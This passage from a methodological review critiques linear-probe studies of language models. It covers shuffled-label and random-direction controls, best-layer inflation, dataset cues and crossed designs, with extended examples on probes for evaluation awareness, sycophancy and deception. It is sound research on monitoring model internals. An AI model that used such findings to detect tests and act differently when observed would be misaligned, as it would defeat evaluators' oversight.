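- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its real success rate, but which questions succeed there becomes random. Probes scored 0.552 and 0.532.

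The within-position score is the better estimate of how much position contributes to the real result, because this control preserves how much success varies along the chain. The real probe beat the control on every task for both models. The smallest margin was 0.042, on a task about judging causes, where Qwen's real AUROC was only 0.524.

Neither control accounts for differences between questions. Some questions may be so easy that almost any inserted state leads to the right answer. A probe that detected easy questions would score well on the real labels, and the within-position shuffle would remove that advantage along with any signal about individual states. Shuffling the labels within each chain would test for this, since it keeps each question's success rate and randomises only which of its states are labelled successful.

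### Shuffling removes the cue too

Shuffling the labels breaks their link to any cue, so chance performance on shuffled labels doesn't show whether the probe's score on the real labels came from a cue.

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained linear probes on four language models to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. The data came from 500 MedQA questions, each of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rewritten in four styles, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. Probes trained on the textbook style reached a mean AUROC of 0.775 on held-out questions in that style. With shuffled training labels, the average over all layers fell to 0.488. Mishra et al. say this confirms that the signal comes from correctness "rather than spurious activation structure".

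Shuffling the labels can't confirm that, and it would have missed a cue in Mishra and colleagues' own data. Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, and a classifier given only the word count reached a reported AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten items. A probe that measured only length would also have fallen to chance on shuffled labels.

A rerun on the original MedQA answers is much better evidence. Word count scores only 0.52 there, while newly trained probes averaged 0.653, so length cannot fully explain the result. But the probes' margin over chance fell from 0.275 to 0.153. Length may account for some of that drop, although rewriting also changes other things about an answer.

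Mishra and colleagues argue that length doesn't affect their comparisons, because they built the inputs for every condition in the same way. This is doubtful for their largest effect, a drop of 0.21 when they applied the same probes to a second exam dataset, MedMCQA. Those items kept their original wording, in which word count scores 0.52, so changing the dataset also removed the length cue. On 100 MedMCQA items that Claude had rewritten, including the answers, the probes scored 0.727, against 0.561 on the original wording. The drop may therefore reflect the loss of a cue as much as the change of medical material.

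### Random directions

Some probes are trained on one kind of data and tested on another. To build a probe for evaluation awareness (a model's representation of a prompt as a test), an experimenter collects prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use, then subtracts one group's average vector from the other's to get the probe's direction. Such a probe cannot memorise the test data, so researchers often compare it with a random direction instead of using a control task.

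The average AUROC of random directions is uninformative because it is exactly 0.5 however easy the two classes are to separate. Reversing a direction *u* reverses the ranking of all the examples, so AUROC(−*u*) = 1 − AUROC(*u*), and *u* and −*u* are equally likely. The spread around 0.5 is informative, and so is the folded score, |AUROC − 0.5|, which is 0.2 for an AUROC of either 0.3 or 0.7.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, gives a formula for how well a random direction typically separates two classes. Let *δ* be the difference between the class averages, Σ the covariance of the vectors and *d* the number of dimensions. Along a random direction of length 1, the squared gap between the classes averages |*δ*|²/*d*, and the variance averages tr(Σ)/*d*, where tr(Σ) is the total variance over all dimensions. Dividing the first average by the second cancels *d*,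 so the typical gap in standard deviations, *d*′, is given by *d*′² ≈ |*δ*|²/tr(Σ). If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For instance, if |*δ*|² is a quarter of the total variance, *d*′ is typically 0.5 and a random direction has an AUROC of about 0.64 or 0.36. The AUROCs of ten such directions would still average close to 0.5. In the models Noël measured, the formula predicts a typical folded AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and the observed value was 0.599. The formula does not predict the differences between models, so it explains only the rough size of the effect.

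*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tested ten random directions per layer and, because their average score stayed near 0.5, concludes that the separation is specific to the fitted direction. Random directions would average near 0.5 in any case, so the evidence comes from the spread of the ten scores instead, which appears only as a shaded band in a graph. The band is narrow, which supports the conclusion. But its exact width matters when the probe's score is the best of many layers, and two descriptions of the control differ on whether the test prompts also changed between draws.

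The same study uses random directions more carefully in another experiment, which tests whether prompts that the probe scores as test-like also lead the model to mention that it is being tested. For each model, it compares the largest absolute correlation across all layers with the largest that random directions achieved. Four of the six models fell below that baseline. Qwen3-32B exceeded it (0.188 against 0.134), as did Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124). Without the baseline, a researcher might have taken the correlation of 0.188 for a moderate relationship.

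A direction drawn uniformly at random from the whole space may also be too weak a baseline. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a direction fitted to real activations tends to pick up that variation. A stricter control keeps the fitting procedure and randomises only the labels. If the prompts come in pairs, the experimenter tosses a coin for each pair to decide which vector to subtract from the other. The study built its directions from 16 pairs, so the coin tosses have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible outcomes, or 32,768 if opposite directions count as one. An experimenter with the saved activations could score all of them without running the model again.

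### The cost of picking the best layer

Researchers often probe every layer of a model and report the highest score, which raises the score that an uninformative probe can reach. With 100 test items in each class, the AUROC under shuffled test labels has a standard error of about 0.041. At a single layer, it differs from 0.5 by more than 0.028, in either direction, half the time. Across *L* independent layers, the largest difference has a median *d* that satisfies P(one layer's difference < *d*)^*L* = 1/2. With 30 layers, *d* is 2.28 standard errors, or about 0.093. An AUROC of 0.593 at the best layer is therefore an ordinary result for a probe that has found nothing.

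| Independent layers | Typical best folded score, 100 items per class | 1,000 items per class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 30 | 0.093 | 0.029 |
| 60 | 0.103 | 0.033 |

Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the output of the layer before. For one set of 15 models, Noël estimates that searching all the layers was equivalent to between 4.0 and 44.5 independent tries, depending on the model. Measuring the floor is therefore safer than calculating it. The experimenter shuffles the labels, uses the same shuffle at every layer, picks the best layer the same way as in the real analysis and records its score. Repeating this a few hundred times with new shuffles gives the floor's average and spread. Alternatively, the experimenter can choose the layer on separate validation data and score only that layer on the test set, which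 brings the expected AUROC back to 0.5.

The result also depends on which labels the experimenter shuffles. The figures in the table are for shuffled test labels. If the experimenter shuffles only the training labels, the probe ends up with an arbitrary direction, and its score on the real test labels can vary much more, for the same reason as with random directions.

Mishra and colleagues compare real scores from the best layer with a shuffled-label score of 0.488 that is averaged over all layers. When the best layer is used for shuffled labels too, the scores average 0.557 over the four models and four styles, and the highest is 0.622. Using the best layer for both makes little difference on the textbook style, where the real probes average 0.775 and the shuffled ones 0.539. On questions in the style of clinical notes, the real scores range from about 0.61 to 0.68 and the shuffled ones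 from 0.55 to 0.61, a much smaller gap than the comparison with 0.488 suggests.

The position of the best layer is even less reliable than its score. Manek (2026) reported that the layer with the strongest signal of evaluation awareness shifts as models grow. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer moved across 26 per cent of the model's depth in the median case and 83 per cent in the worst. Several layers score almost equally well, so small changes in the data determine which one scores highest. The best layer's position is therefore too unstable to show whether the shift Manek reported is real.

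### Content-free directions for evaluation awareness

Noël also measured a floor for Manek's published scores on four Qwen2.5 models. Manek had built each direction from 204 pairs of prompts and reported the highest folded score over the layers on a set of 400 test-like and ordinary prompts. Noël kept this procedure but chose at random which prompt in each pair to label as the test, and repeated this 200 times. The resulting directions contain no information about which prompt in a pair represents a test, yet they still reached between 70 and 116 per cent of the published scores.

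Manek's released code formats the prompts in two ways, as a "system" or "user" rendering, and doesn't record which one produced the published numbers. Noël therefore calculated the floor for both. For the smallest model, the published score is 0.211, and the floor is 0.148 with one rendering and 0.206 with the other. The score is therefore either 2.07 or 0.18 standard deviations above the floor. For the largest model, the published score of 0.190 is below both floors, 0.220 and 0.203. One of the four models scores at least two standard deviations above its floor with the system rendering, two others do with the user rendering, and none does with both.

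Most of the directions probably still carry some signal, although few are convincing individually. Noël ran the same kind of test on 11 combinations of model and concept, with refusal of harmful requests as the second concept. Only three scored at least two standard deviations above the floor, but the median was 1.8 standard deviations above it. If the directions were no better than arbitrary ones, the median should have been near the floor. The combinations share models and data, however, so the results are not fully independent.

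The choice of floor also affects whether a result passes. Noël tried random directions that change gradually from layer to layer, as the real ones do. Their floor was higher, because they still varied more than real directions between distant layers and so had more independent chances at a high score. Of the seven models for which Noël had built directions, six scored below this floor, but only three scored below the floor from randomised labels. Noël treats the randomised-label floor as the main one, since a higher floor makes it easier to dismiss a result.

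Arbitrary directions do so well because the two groups of test prompts differ in almost every respect. The test-like prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the ordinary ones are real user requests. A classifier that uses only word counts separates them with an AUROC of 0.993, relying on words such as "choice" in the test-like prompts and "write" and "message" in the ordinary ones. Length alone gives 0.595. Comparing the word-count classifier with the probe is not quite fair, because the classifier trains on labelled examples of these prompts. But its score shows that any direction related to format will do well on this dataset. The format experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct exposed the same problem.

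The wording of the prompts that define the direction mattered even more. Noël wrote six introductions that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, and used each of the 36 pairings with identical task texts. Directions built from the same pairing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different pairings averaged only 0.37.

These differences were large enough to reverse a conclusion about model size. Across the four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and the log of the parameter count ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. With the same test introduction, it was +0.94 when the ordinary prompts described an agent in the middle of a job and −0.82 when they described a private chat. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes aren't just noise, because when Noël split the test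 items in half, the slopes from the two halves agreed closely, with an estimated reliability of 0.874 for the full set.

Only 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores came from consistent differences between the four models. More test items would hardly help, because the models rank differently under different introductions. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine or ten combinations. But the figures vary by model family, and in OLMo-2 the models accounted for 13.1 per cent of the variance.

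One published scaling result survives the correction that Noël could make. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that evaluation awareness increases with size across 15 models, with a correlation of 0.600. The advantage from picking the best layer makes up 30 per cent of a typical score in that study, but it is about as large for small models as for large ones, so subtracting it lowers the correlation only to 0.561. The subtraction does not correct for the wording and format of the prompts. Testing the directions themselves would require the original prompt pairs and new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters, so it is still unknown whether the trend would survive that stricter control.

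## Finding dataset cues and re-scoring without them

Randomising vectors, weights or labels shows whether a probe's score depends on them, but not which feature of the text the probe relies on. To find that feature, the experimenter has to guess a possible cue, measure how well it predicts the labels on its own, and score the probe again on data where the cue no longer helps. Six kinds of cue come up repeatedly in probing datasets.

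| Cue | How it predicts the label | Test of the cue alone | Way to score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | One label is much more common | Always give the commonest label | AUROC, or a test set with equal classes |
| Repeated items | Test items also occur in training, usually with the same label | A lookup table from training items to labels | Remove the repeats, or hold out whole words |
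| Telling words | Some words occur mostly with one label | A classifier on word counts | Hold out whole topics or templates |
| Length | One class has longer texts | A classifier on length alone | Give both classes the same spread of lengths |
| Format | One class has more answer options, digits or line breaks | A classifier on punctuation and short character sequences | Put both classes in the same format |
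| Data source | The classes come from different websites, dates or hospitals | A classifier that knows only the source | Hold out whole sources |

The length test needs no training. The experimenter uses the number of characters as the score and calculates its AUROC, subtracting the result from 1 if it is below 0.5. The test misses the cue if one class contains both the shortest and the longest texts, so a classifier on length bands is safer. To remove the cue, Braun sorts the items into ten length bands and randomly discards items until both classes have the same distribution over the bands.

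Holding out a source means training the probe on all the other sources and testing it on that one. This only works if each source supplies both labels. If all the positives come from one website and all the negatives from another, no split can separate the source from the property, and the experimenter needs new data with both labels from each website.

### Repeated words in seventeen datasets

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, looked for repeated items in 17 datasets that earlier researchers had used to probe for grammar and meaning. The datasets cover ten tasks:

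- tagging parts of speech
- recognising named entities
- labelling the phrases in a sentence's grammatical tree
- chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases
- predicting whether one word depends on another
- naming the type of dependency
- finding semantic roles, such as who did what
- finding proto-roles, which are properties such as whether a participant changes state
- naming the relation between two nouns
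- resolving coreference

Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on each of four encoders. These were BERT, RoBERTa and a copy of each with randomly initialised weights. Each item was a word or phrase, or a pair of them. They represented a word or phrase by averaging the encoder's top-layer vectors for its tokens, and a pair by averaging the two resulting vectors.

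They measured memorisation with three heuristics:

- **Mem-Exact** is the percentage of test items that occur in the training data with only one label. If "Google" is always an organisation in training, a probe can classify it by memory.
- **Mem-Freq** is the percentage of test items that occur in the training data and that the distribution of their training labels classifies correctly. It allows for items with several labels, such as "Google" the company and "Google" the search engine.
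- **Mem-Uniform** is a baseline that samples the label from a uniform distribution instead of the training distribution.

For each heuristic, they removed the test items it could classify and scored the same trained probes on the rest. They report the drop as a percentage of the original accuracy. On the English Web Treebank (EWT), a corpus of web text, the Mem-Exact filter reduced the linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy by 15.5 per cent for BERT, to 79.7 per cent, and by 59.2 per cent for its random copy, to 25.9 per cent.

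The random copies had the larger drop on 11 of the 17 datasets, and on 8 of those the drop was more than twice as large. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that probes on random encoders rely more on memorisation, and that biased datasets largely explain why random encoders seemed to perform about as well as trained ones in earlier work.

They do not report the unfiltered scores, but dividing the filtered score by (1 − drop) recovers them. The table lists the recovered scores for BERT and the linear probe on nine of the datasets. All figures are percentages.

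| Task and dataset | Mem-Exact share | All items: BERT | Random copy | Filtered: BERT | Random copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, EWT | 89.7 | 94.4 | 63.5 | 79.7 | 25.9 |
| Part of speech, Penn Treebank | 97.1 | 96.8 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 24.8 |
| Named entities, CoNLL-2003 | 86.9 | 96.8 | 82.8 | 88.0 | 54.3 |
| Named entities, OntoNotes | 70.5 | 92.9 | 50.7 | 88.0 | 35.8 |
| Chunking, CoNLL-2000 | 89.9 | 92.6 | 67.5 | 81.4 | 50.3 |
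| Phrase labels, OntoNotes | 45.0 | 71.7 | 46.2 | 62.2 | 38.2 |
| Dependency type, EWT | 38.0 | 76.0 | 46.1 | 69.4 | 32.6 |
| Dependency prediction, Penn Treebank | 68.0 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 64.5 | 63.1 |
| Pronoun resolution, DPR | 29.0 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 48.4 | 49.7 |

### The exceptions

On dependency prediction, filtering hardly separates the encoders from their random copies. With a linear probe on the Penn Treebank, RoBERTa scores 63.9 per cent and its random copy 64.2. This is partly because a linear probe, as in the word-order task, can't respond to how the two words fit together unless the encoder has already stored that in each vector. The probe with a hidden layer does better on the filtered items, scoring 86.7 per cent for BERT and 80.1 for its random copy.

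The random copy scored 80.1 per cent, so the filter probably left some other cue in place. Distance is one candidate, because words that depend on each other are often close together. BERT adds a vector for each token's position, which a probe may be able to read even when the weights are random.

In the pronoun resolution task, the probe has to decide whether a pronoun refers to a given phrase in sentences chosen to be hard. With a linear probe, BERT and its random copy both score about 50 per cent before and after filtering, so BERT has no advantage for filtering to reveal. BERT does clearly better only with the larger probe, scoring 59.9 per cent on the filtered items against 49.7 for its random copy.

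In the OntoNotes coreference set, class imbalance hid the effect of another cue. With linear probes, accuracy rose after filtering, by 2.9 per cent for BERT and 7.4 per cent for its random copy. The right answer was "no" for 78.33 per cent of the test pairs. When Ray Choudhury and Kalra resampled the set to equalise the classes, filtering lowered accuracy, as they had expected. Accuracy then fell more for the random copies than for the trained models. With the larger probe, the difference was 19.3 points for BERT and 7.1 for RoBERTa, and with the linear probe it was 3.5 and 8.7 points. On the balanced set, BERT scored 70.5 per cent with the linear probe, compared with 60.4 per cent for its random copy.

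### How much the filter guarantees

The recovered scores undermine part of Ray Choudhury and Kalra's argument. On EWT part of speech, BERT was already 31 points ahead of its random copy before filtering. With a linear probe, it led by at least 10 points on 12 of the 16 datasets other than coreference. Dataset bias can't have been hiding differences that were already this large. On phrase labels, filtering even narrowed the lead slightly, from 25.5 points to 24.0.

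The near-ties in earlier work came from different encoders than Ray Choudhury and Kalra's. Zhang and Bowman used an untrained LSTM, and Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings below the random layers. Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised a whole transformer and probed its top layer, where word identity is probably much harder to read. To test whether repeated items explain the near-ties, someone would have to apply the filter to the encoders that produced them.

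The filtering itself also partly causes a large drop for the random copy. If a probe has learned only a lookup table, and a filter removes every item the table gets right, the probe scores zero on the remaining items, apart from lucky guesses on words it has never seen. This would happen with any dataset and any encoder, so the drop confirms that the probe was memorising but gives no evidence about grammar.

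The probe on the actual random copy memorised poorly. If the filter removed a share *s* of the items, the original accuracy is *sR* + (1 − *s*)*F*, where *R* is the accuracy on the removed items and *F* is that on the rest. With the published share of 89.7 per cent for EWT, *R* is 96 per cent for BERT and 68 per cent for the random copy. A lookup table would get nearly all of the removed items right. The random copy therefore lost many points on easy items because the probe couldn't reliably recognise the words.

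This calculation depends on the published shares, which do not fit the definitions. Mem-Freq should classify everything that Mem-Exact can, yet its published share is lower on all 17 datasets. The Mem-Exact share for the Penn Treebank, 97.1 per cent, is also implausibly high, because giving every English word its usual tag is right only about 90 per cent of the time, and that figure already includes the words with a single tag. The filter may have removed more than the definition says, for instance every item that occurred in training with the same label.

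BERT's 79.7 per cent is the most informative number in the study because the filter does not guarantee it. The same linear probe scored only 25.9 per cent on the same items with random weights, so BERT's training made something available beyond a list of memorised words. That could be context or learned similarity between words. For example, if "blogging" never occurs in the probe's training data, the probe can still tag it as a verb if its vector is close to that of "writing". Testing random layers above BERT's trained embeddings would help to separate the two explanations, but Ray Choudhury and Kalra did not do this.

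Splitting the data by word is a fairer test of memorisation than filtering, because the split doesn't depend on the labels. With this split, a lookup table scores no better than the class prior. A filter that removes the examples the table gets right and keeps the ones it gets wrong pushes the score below that level, which makes any probe that memorises look weaker than it is.

### Their doubt about description length

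Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question whether probing needs Voita and Titov's description-length method, which distinguished trained from random encoders when accuracy did not. They start from a standard formula for the length of a code, *L* = −log *P*(*D* | *θ*) + *K*, where *D* is the labelled data, *θ* is the best-fitting probe weights, and *K* is the length added by the probe's complexity. For a simple model with *p* weights and a large number *n* of examples, *K* is about (*p*/2) log *n*.

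This term depends only on *p* and *n*, which are the same for both encoders, so it cancels out and the comparison depends only on how well each probe fits the labels. An ordinary classifier already measures that, so on this view a description-length probe has no inherent advantage when the dataset is large.

The argument is incomplete even for large datasets, because two probes can have the same accuracy while one assigns much higher probabilities to the right labels, which changes the first term of the formula. The approximation also requires many more examples than weights. The larger probe has about 787,000 weights in its first layer alone, but there are only 204,607 training items for EWT part of speech and 1,787 for pronoun resolution.

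Voita and Titov's online code is also shorter when a probe learns quickly from the encoder, and the formula leaves this out. Ray Choudhury and Kalra give no code lengths for their filtered datasets, so they have not shown that the two methods agree there. They limit their claim to large datasets of this kind and say it is not a general criticism of information-theoretic probes.

### Text-only baselines

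A lookup table only detects exact repeats, but most current studies probe whole prompts or answers, which rarely repeat. The cues are more likely to be individual words, so the usual test is a text-only baseline built on TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). TF-IDF counts the words in each text and gives less weight to words that occur in many of the texts. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word, just as a linear probe learns one weight per dimension.

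*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) shows how to make the comparison fair. Its probes and text-only classifiers both predict whether a prompt is unsafe, using the same eight-way split. Each text-only classifier uses one of four inputs: single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, or the number of characters alone. The best one, which uses character sequences, serves as the baseline. The study then trains every probe and text-only classifier on all 450 original prompts and tests them on an independent set.

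*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds baselines that use features a person might suspect, such as the number of digits, commas and capitalised words, whether the question mentions a year, and its subject area. It counts a probe as evidence about the model only to the extent that the probe beats the strongest of these baselines.

Text-only baselines can change how impressive a probe's score looks. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a description expressed with 63.6 per cent accuracy. With shuffled labels it scored 10.6 per cent, 53 points lower. But a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only weighted word counts, scored 54.6 per cent, just 9 points below the probe. A probe on the model's initial token embeddings scored almost the same, 54.5 per cent, which suggests that both relied on vocabulary.

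The result is similar when a property has six possible values. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) tested whether a model represents how demanding a question is on Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level educational scale. TF-IDF reached 73 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for chance. A classifier on sentence embeddings from a separate encoder reached only 62 per cent. The more sophisticated baseline was weaker, so it is worth running several.

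How much a probe adds over a TF-IDF baseline depends on the property. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.904 for TF-IDF on toxic language, which often contains obvious words. On sentiment, TF-IDF reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for the language model's representations. The paper attributes this gap to expressions such as "not bad", whose meaning is lost when the words are treated separately.

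Averaging over categories can also hide a strong cue. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probed for the kind of operation a model performs at each step of its written reasoning. The probes beat the best text-only classifier on average in all three models. But for decomposition, where the model breaks a problem into parts, the text-only classifier did slightly better because the wording is stereotyped. The same study checked whether position was a cue by scoring one model's probe separately within each fifth of the reasoning. The AUROC stayed between 0.916 and 0.973, so position can't explain most of the result.

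### Why a lead over word counts is not conclusive

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), TF-IDF detected sycophantic answers with AUROCs of up to 0.88 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.97 on Gemma-3-12B-IT. Probes beat it by 0.03 to 0.08 AUROC on Llama and by 0.01 to 0.03 on Gemma. The study acknowledges that the Gemma probe may rely partly on surface features, but concludes that the probes must capture some structure "not recoverable from text alone". That does not follow, because the model computed its vectors from that text, and a better text classifier might recover the same structure.

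A probe can also beat word counts by using the same cue more effectively. Suppose that sycophantic answers in a dataset contain more praise. A TF-IDF classifier can learn that "great" and "brilliant" predict the label, but it has no weight for "splendid" if that word occurs only in the test set. A language model gives all three words similar vectors, so a probe can learn to detect praise in general. It will then beat the TF-IDF classifier, even though it has learned only that sycophancy tends to come with praise.

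A probe's lead over word counts may shrink as the labelled dataset grows, even if the encoder stays the same. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the TF-IDF score for toxicity was 0.836 with 500 labelled texts and 0.904 with about 5,000. Plotting the probe and TF-IDF scores against the number of training examples would show whether the lead shrinks.

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can also overstate the probe's lead, as Braun showed on simulated data. Classifiers with more features estimate their weights less accurately from the same number of examples. When Braun increased the baseline's features from 96 to 1,200, its accuracy fell from 65.2 to 57.0 per cent, although the classes were equally easy to separate in principle. This increased the probe's apparent lead by 8 points. In 98.8 per cent of runs, a test based on the probe's best layer then reported a difference that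 did not exist, compared with 3.0 per cent with the small baseline.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* subtracts the strongest baseline's score from the probe's score at its best layer. The probe uses only 16 compressed dimensions for 784 questions, while the TF-IDF baseline can have one feature for every word or word pair that occurs in at least two questions. Compressing the TF-IDF features to 16 dimensions too, and tuning the regularization penalty separately for each classifier, would make the comparison fairer.

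Testing on examples where the cue gives the wrong answer provides stronger evidence. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the kind of capability a request calls for, and included 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right 79.1 per cent of the time on the aspect that the wording targeted, while classifiers on word sequences and on sentence embeddings scored about 62 per cent. Word-based classifiers score low partly because of how the examples were chosen, as with a filtered dataset, but that choice does not explain the probes' high score.

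### A baseline that reads too little

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* combines a text-only baseline with held-out templates. It probes five models for judgements about people in short stories, such as whether a person acted intentionally or could have foreseen the harm. The baseline uses sequences of three to five characters, so it can pick up word fragments shared by "intend" and "unintentional". For the constructed stories, the study trains each probe on seven types of scenario and tests it on the eighth, so a probe can't score well by recognising a familiar setting.

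The probes beat the baseline at most layers in the three larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For intention and obligation, their balanced accuracy approached 90 per cent. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* says that the result is less consistent when all models and layers are considered, and that beating the baseline does not rule out every lexical cue.

In the constructed stories, the text-only baseline is also at a disadvantage because it reads the story without the question. In one example, a general orders a strike without knowing that workers are inside the building, and a platoon leader who does know picks that building as the target. The correct foreknowledge label is "no" for the general and "yes" for the platoon leader. The baseline gets the same input for both, so it must give the same answer, while the model has read which person the question is about.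 Adding the question to the baseline's input would remove this advantage.

### Dates and hospitals

A text-only baseline can also show, before anyone trains a probe, that a dataset is unfit for the question. Braun requires a surface-text classifier when probing for signs that a model's training data included a benchmark. This classifier combines character sequences, averaged token embeddings, simple statistics such as length and the share of digits, and word probabilities from a separate language model.

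The surface classifier reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.856, where chance is 0.5, on WikiMIA, a standard dataset whose seen and unseen texts come from different dates. It scored between 0.490 and 0.521 on texts from the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large public corpus. It scored between 0.508 and 0.515 on a benchmark that other researchers had split at random before training a model on one half.

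Braun's method therefore gives no verdict on WikiMIA, although the probe's results there looked positive. On the Pile, where the surface classifier performed at chance, the probe detected no signal. A surface classifier's chance performance is evidence only about the features it includes, and Braun recommends publishing the list of features so that other researchers can add to it.

The effect of a data source can be even stronger outside language. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) tested five encoders trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Zare used linear probes to predict which of two datasets a recording came from. One dataset covers 88 people, some with dementia, and the other has 1,187 recordings from a hospital in Seoul. The AUROC was 1.000 for every encoder.

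With shuffled labels, the average AUROC for each encoder was between 0.488 and 0.506. With the true labels, the AUROC stayed at 1.000 when Zare used 88 recordings from each dataset, so class imbalance was not responsible. For one encoder, REVE, Zare also limited both datasets to the same range of frequencies and rescaled every four-second segment, and the AUROC was still above 0.999. The datasets differ in equipment, preparation, population and diagnoses, so we can't tell from this result which of these differences the probes used.

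If a researcher took the healthy people from one dataset and the dementia patients from the other, a probe that detected only the dataset would reach an AUROC of 1.000, and a control with shuffled labels would not reveal the problem. Pooling both datasets in full would be much safer but would still leave a cue, because dementia is more common in the first dataset (59 of 88 people) than in the second (311 of 1,187 recordings). A probe that detected only the dataset would then reach an AUROC of 0.56.

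Zare avoided this problem by training and testing each diagnostic probe within one dataset. As the equivalent of a text-only baseline, Zare used a classifier trained on simple signal statistics, such as the power in each frequency band. On the Seoul recordings, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.734 for distinguishing normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia, while the five encoders scored between 0.527 and 0.677.

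Some patients in Seoul had more than one recording, so the same person could appear in both the training and test data. The public files don't identify patients, but they include a version of the test set without known overlaps, which leaves out 65 of the 237 recordings. On this version, the simple classifier still led REVE by 0.717 to 0.565, but its lead was about five points smaller than on the full test set. Repeated patients may have inflated the simple baseline's advantage, so experimenters need to check baselines for leaks as carefully as they check probes.

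## Building data that separates the property from its cues

If every test prompt in a dataset is a multiple-choice question and every ordinary prompt is a chat message, splitting or filtering the data cannot show whether a probe has learned to detect tests or multiple-choice questions. The experimenter has to build examples that have the cue without the property, or the property without the cue. They can either match the classes on the cue, so that test and ordinary prompts share the same format, or cross the cue with the property, so that each class includes both formats.

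### Matching and crossing

Matching gives the cue the same distribution in both classes. In its strictest form, the examples come in pairs that differ in only one respect. For example, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, placed the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and trained deception probes to tell the two apart. The statement cannot predict the label because it is the same in both cases.

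Matching removes the cues that the experimenter thought of, and the probe learns whatever difference remains. The instruction still predicts the label perfectly, so its wording strongly affects the probe's score. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC. On one test set, the default pair scored 0.374 and the best alternative 0.697.

Crossing the property with the cue makes the cue vary within each class. If each has two values, there are four combinations. Suppose a probe's score is *s* = *ay* + *bc*, where *y* is 1 or −1 depending on the property and *c* is 1 or −1 depending on the cue. The usual dataset contains only the two combinations where *c* = *y*, so *s* = (*a* + *b*)*y* and the result depends only on the sum of *a* and *b*. In the other two, *c* = −*y*, so *s* = (*a* − *b*)*y*. The probe ranks these examples correctly if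 *a* is larger than *b*, and in reverse order if *b* is larger.

An experimenter can therefore train the probe on the two usual cells and test it on the other two. The probe must stay unchanged during the test, because retraining would let it learn a new rule. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, uses the term "strong decodability" for a signal that an unchanged probe can still decode after a controlled change to the input.

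### Evaluation prompts in four cells

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova combined each prompt context (evaluation or deployment, meaning real use) with each format (benchmark or casual). The probe is a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's vector for the last token of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts the probe classified as evaluation at layer 24. Such probes are usually trained only on the kinds of prompts in the first and third rows.

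| Prompts | Context | Format | Usual training | Training on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations | Deployment | Casual | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark items | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

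The ShareGPT requests were originally much shorter than the benchmark questions, with median lengths of 113 and 248 characters. Devbunova matched the two sets over 30 length bins, which left 1,076 prompts in each set. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the benchmark versions of the user requests.

The usual probe's scores on its own two cells mean little because they come from its 2,152 training prompts, few enough for a linear probe to fit under any labelling. On the other two cells, it correctly classified only 5.5 per cent of the rewritten requests and none of the MuTual lines, while guessing would get half of each right. In the notation above, *b* is much larger than *a*. The false-alarm rate stayed between 94.3 and 94.6 per cent at all five layers for which Devbunova gives figures.

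Two further rewrites show that the probe responds far more to layout than to tone. When DeepSeek-V3 made the user requests formal and impersonal but left them as free text, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. When DeepSeek-V3 also gave them a benchmark layout, the probe classified 88 to 91 per cent as evaluation.

DeepSeek-V3 had mistakenly filled in answers to some of the rewritten items, which hid part of the effect of format. The probe classified only 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation with these answers left in, compared with 94 to 95 per cent after Devbunova removed them.

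Devbunova then trained a second probe on 80 per cent of the prompts from all four cells and tested it on the rest. False alarms on rewritten requests fell to 7.2 per cent, and the probe classified every MuTual line as evaluation. Devbunova concludes that this probe "successfully learns the underlying concept".

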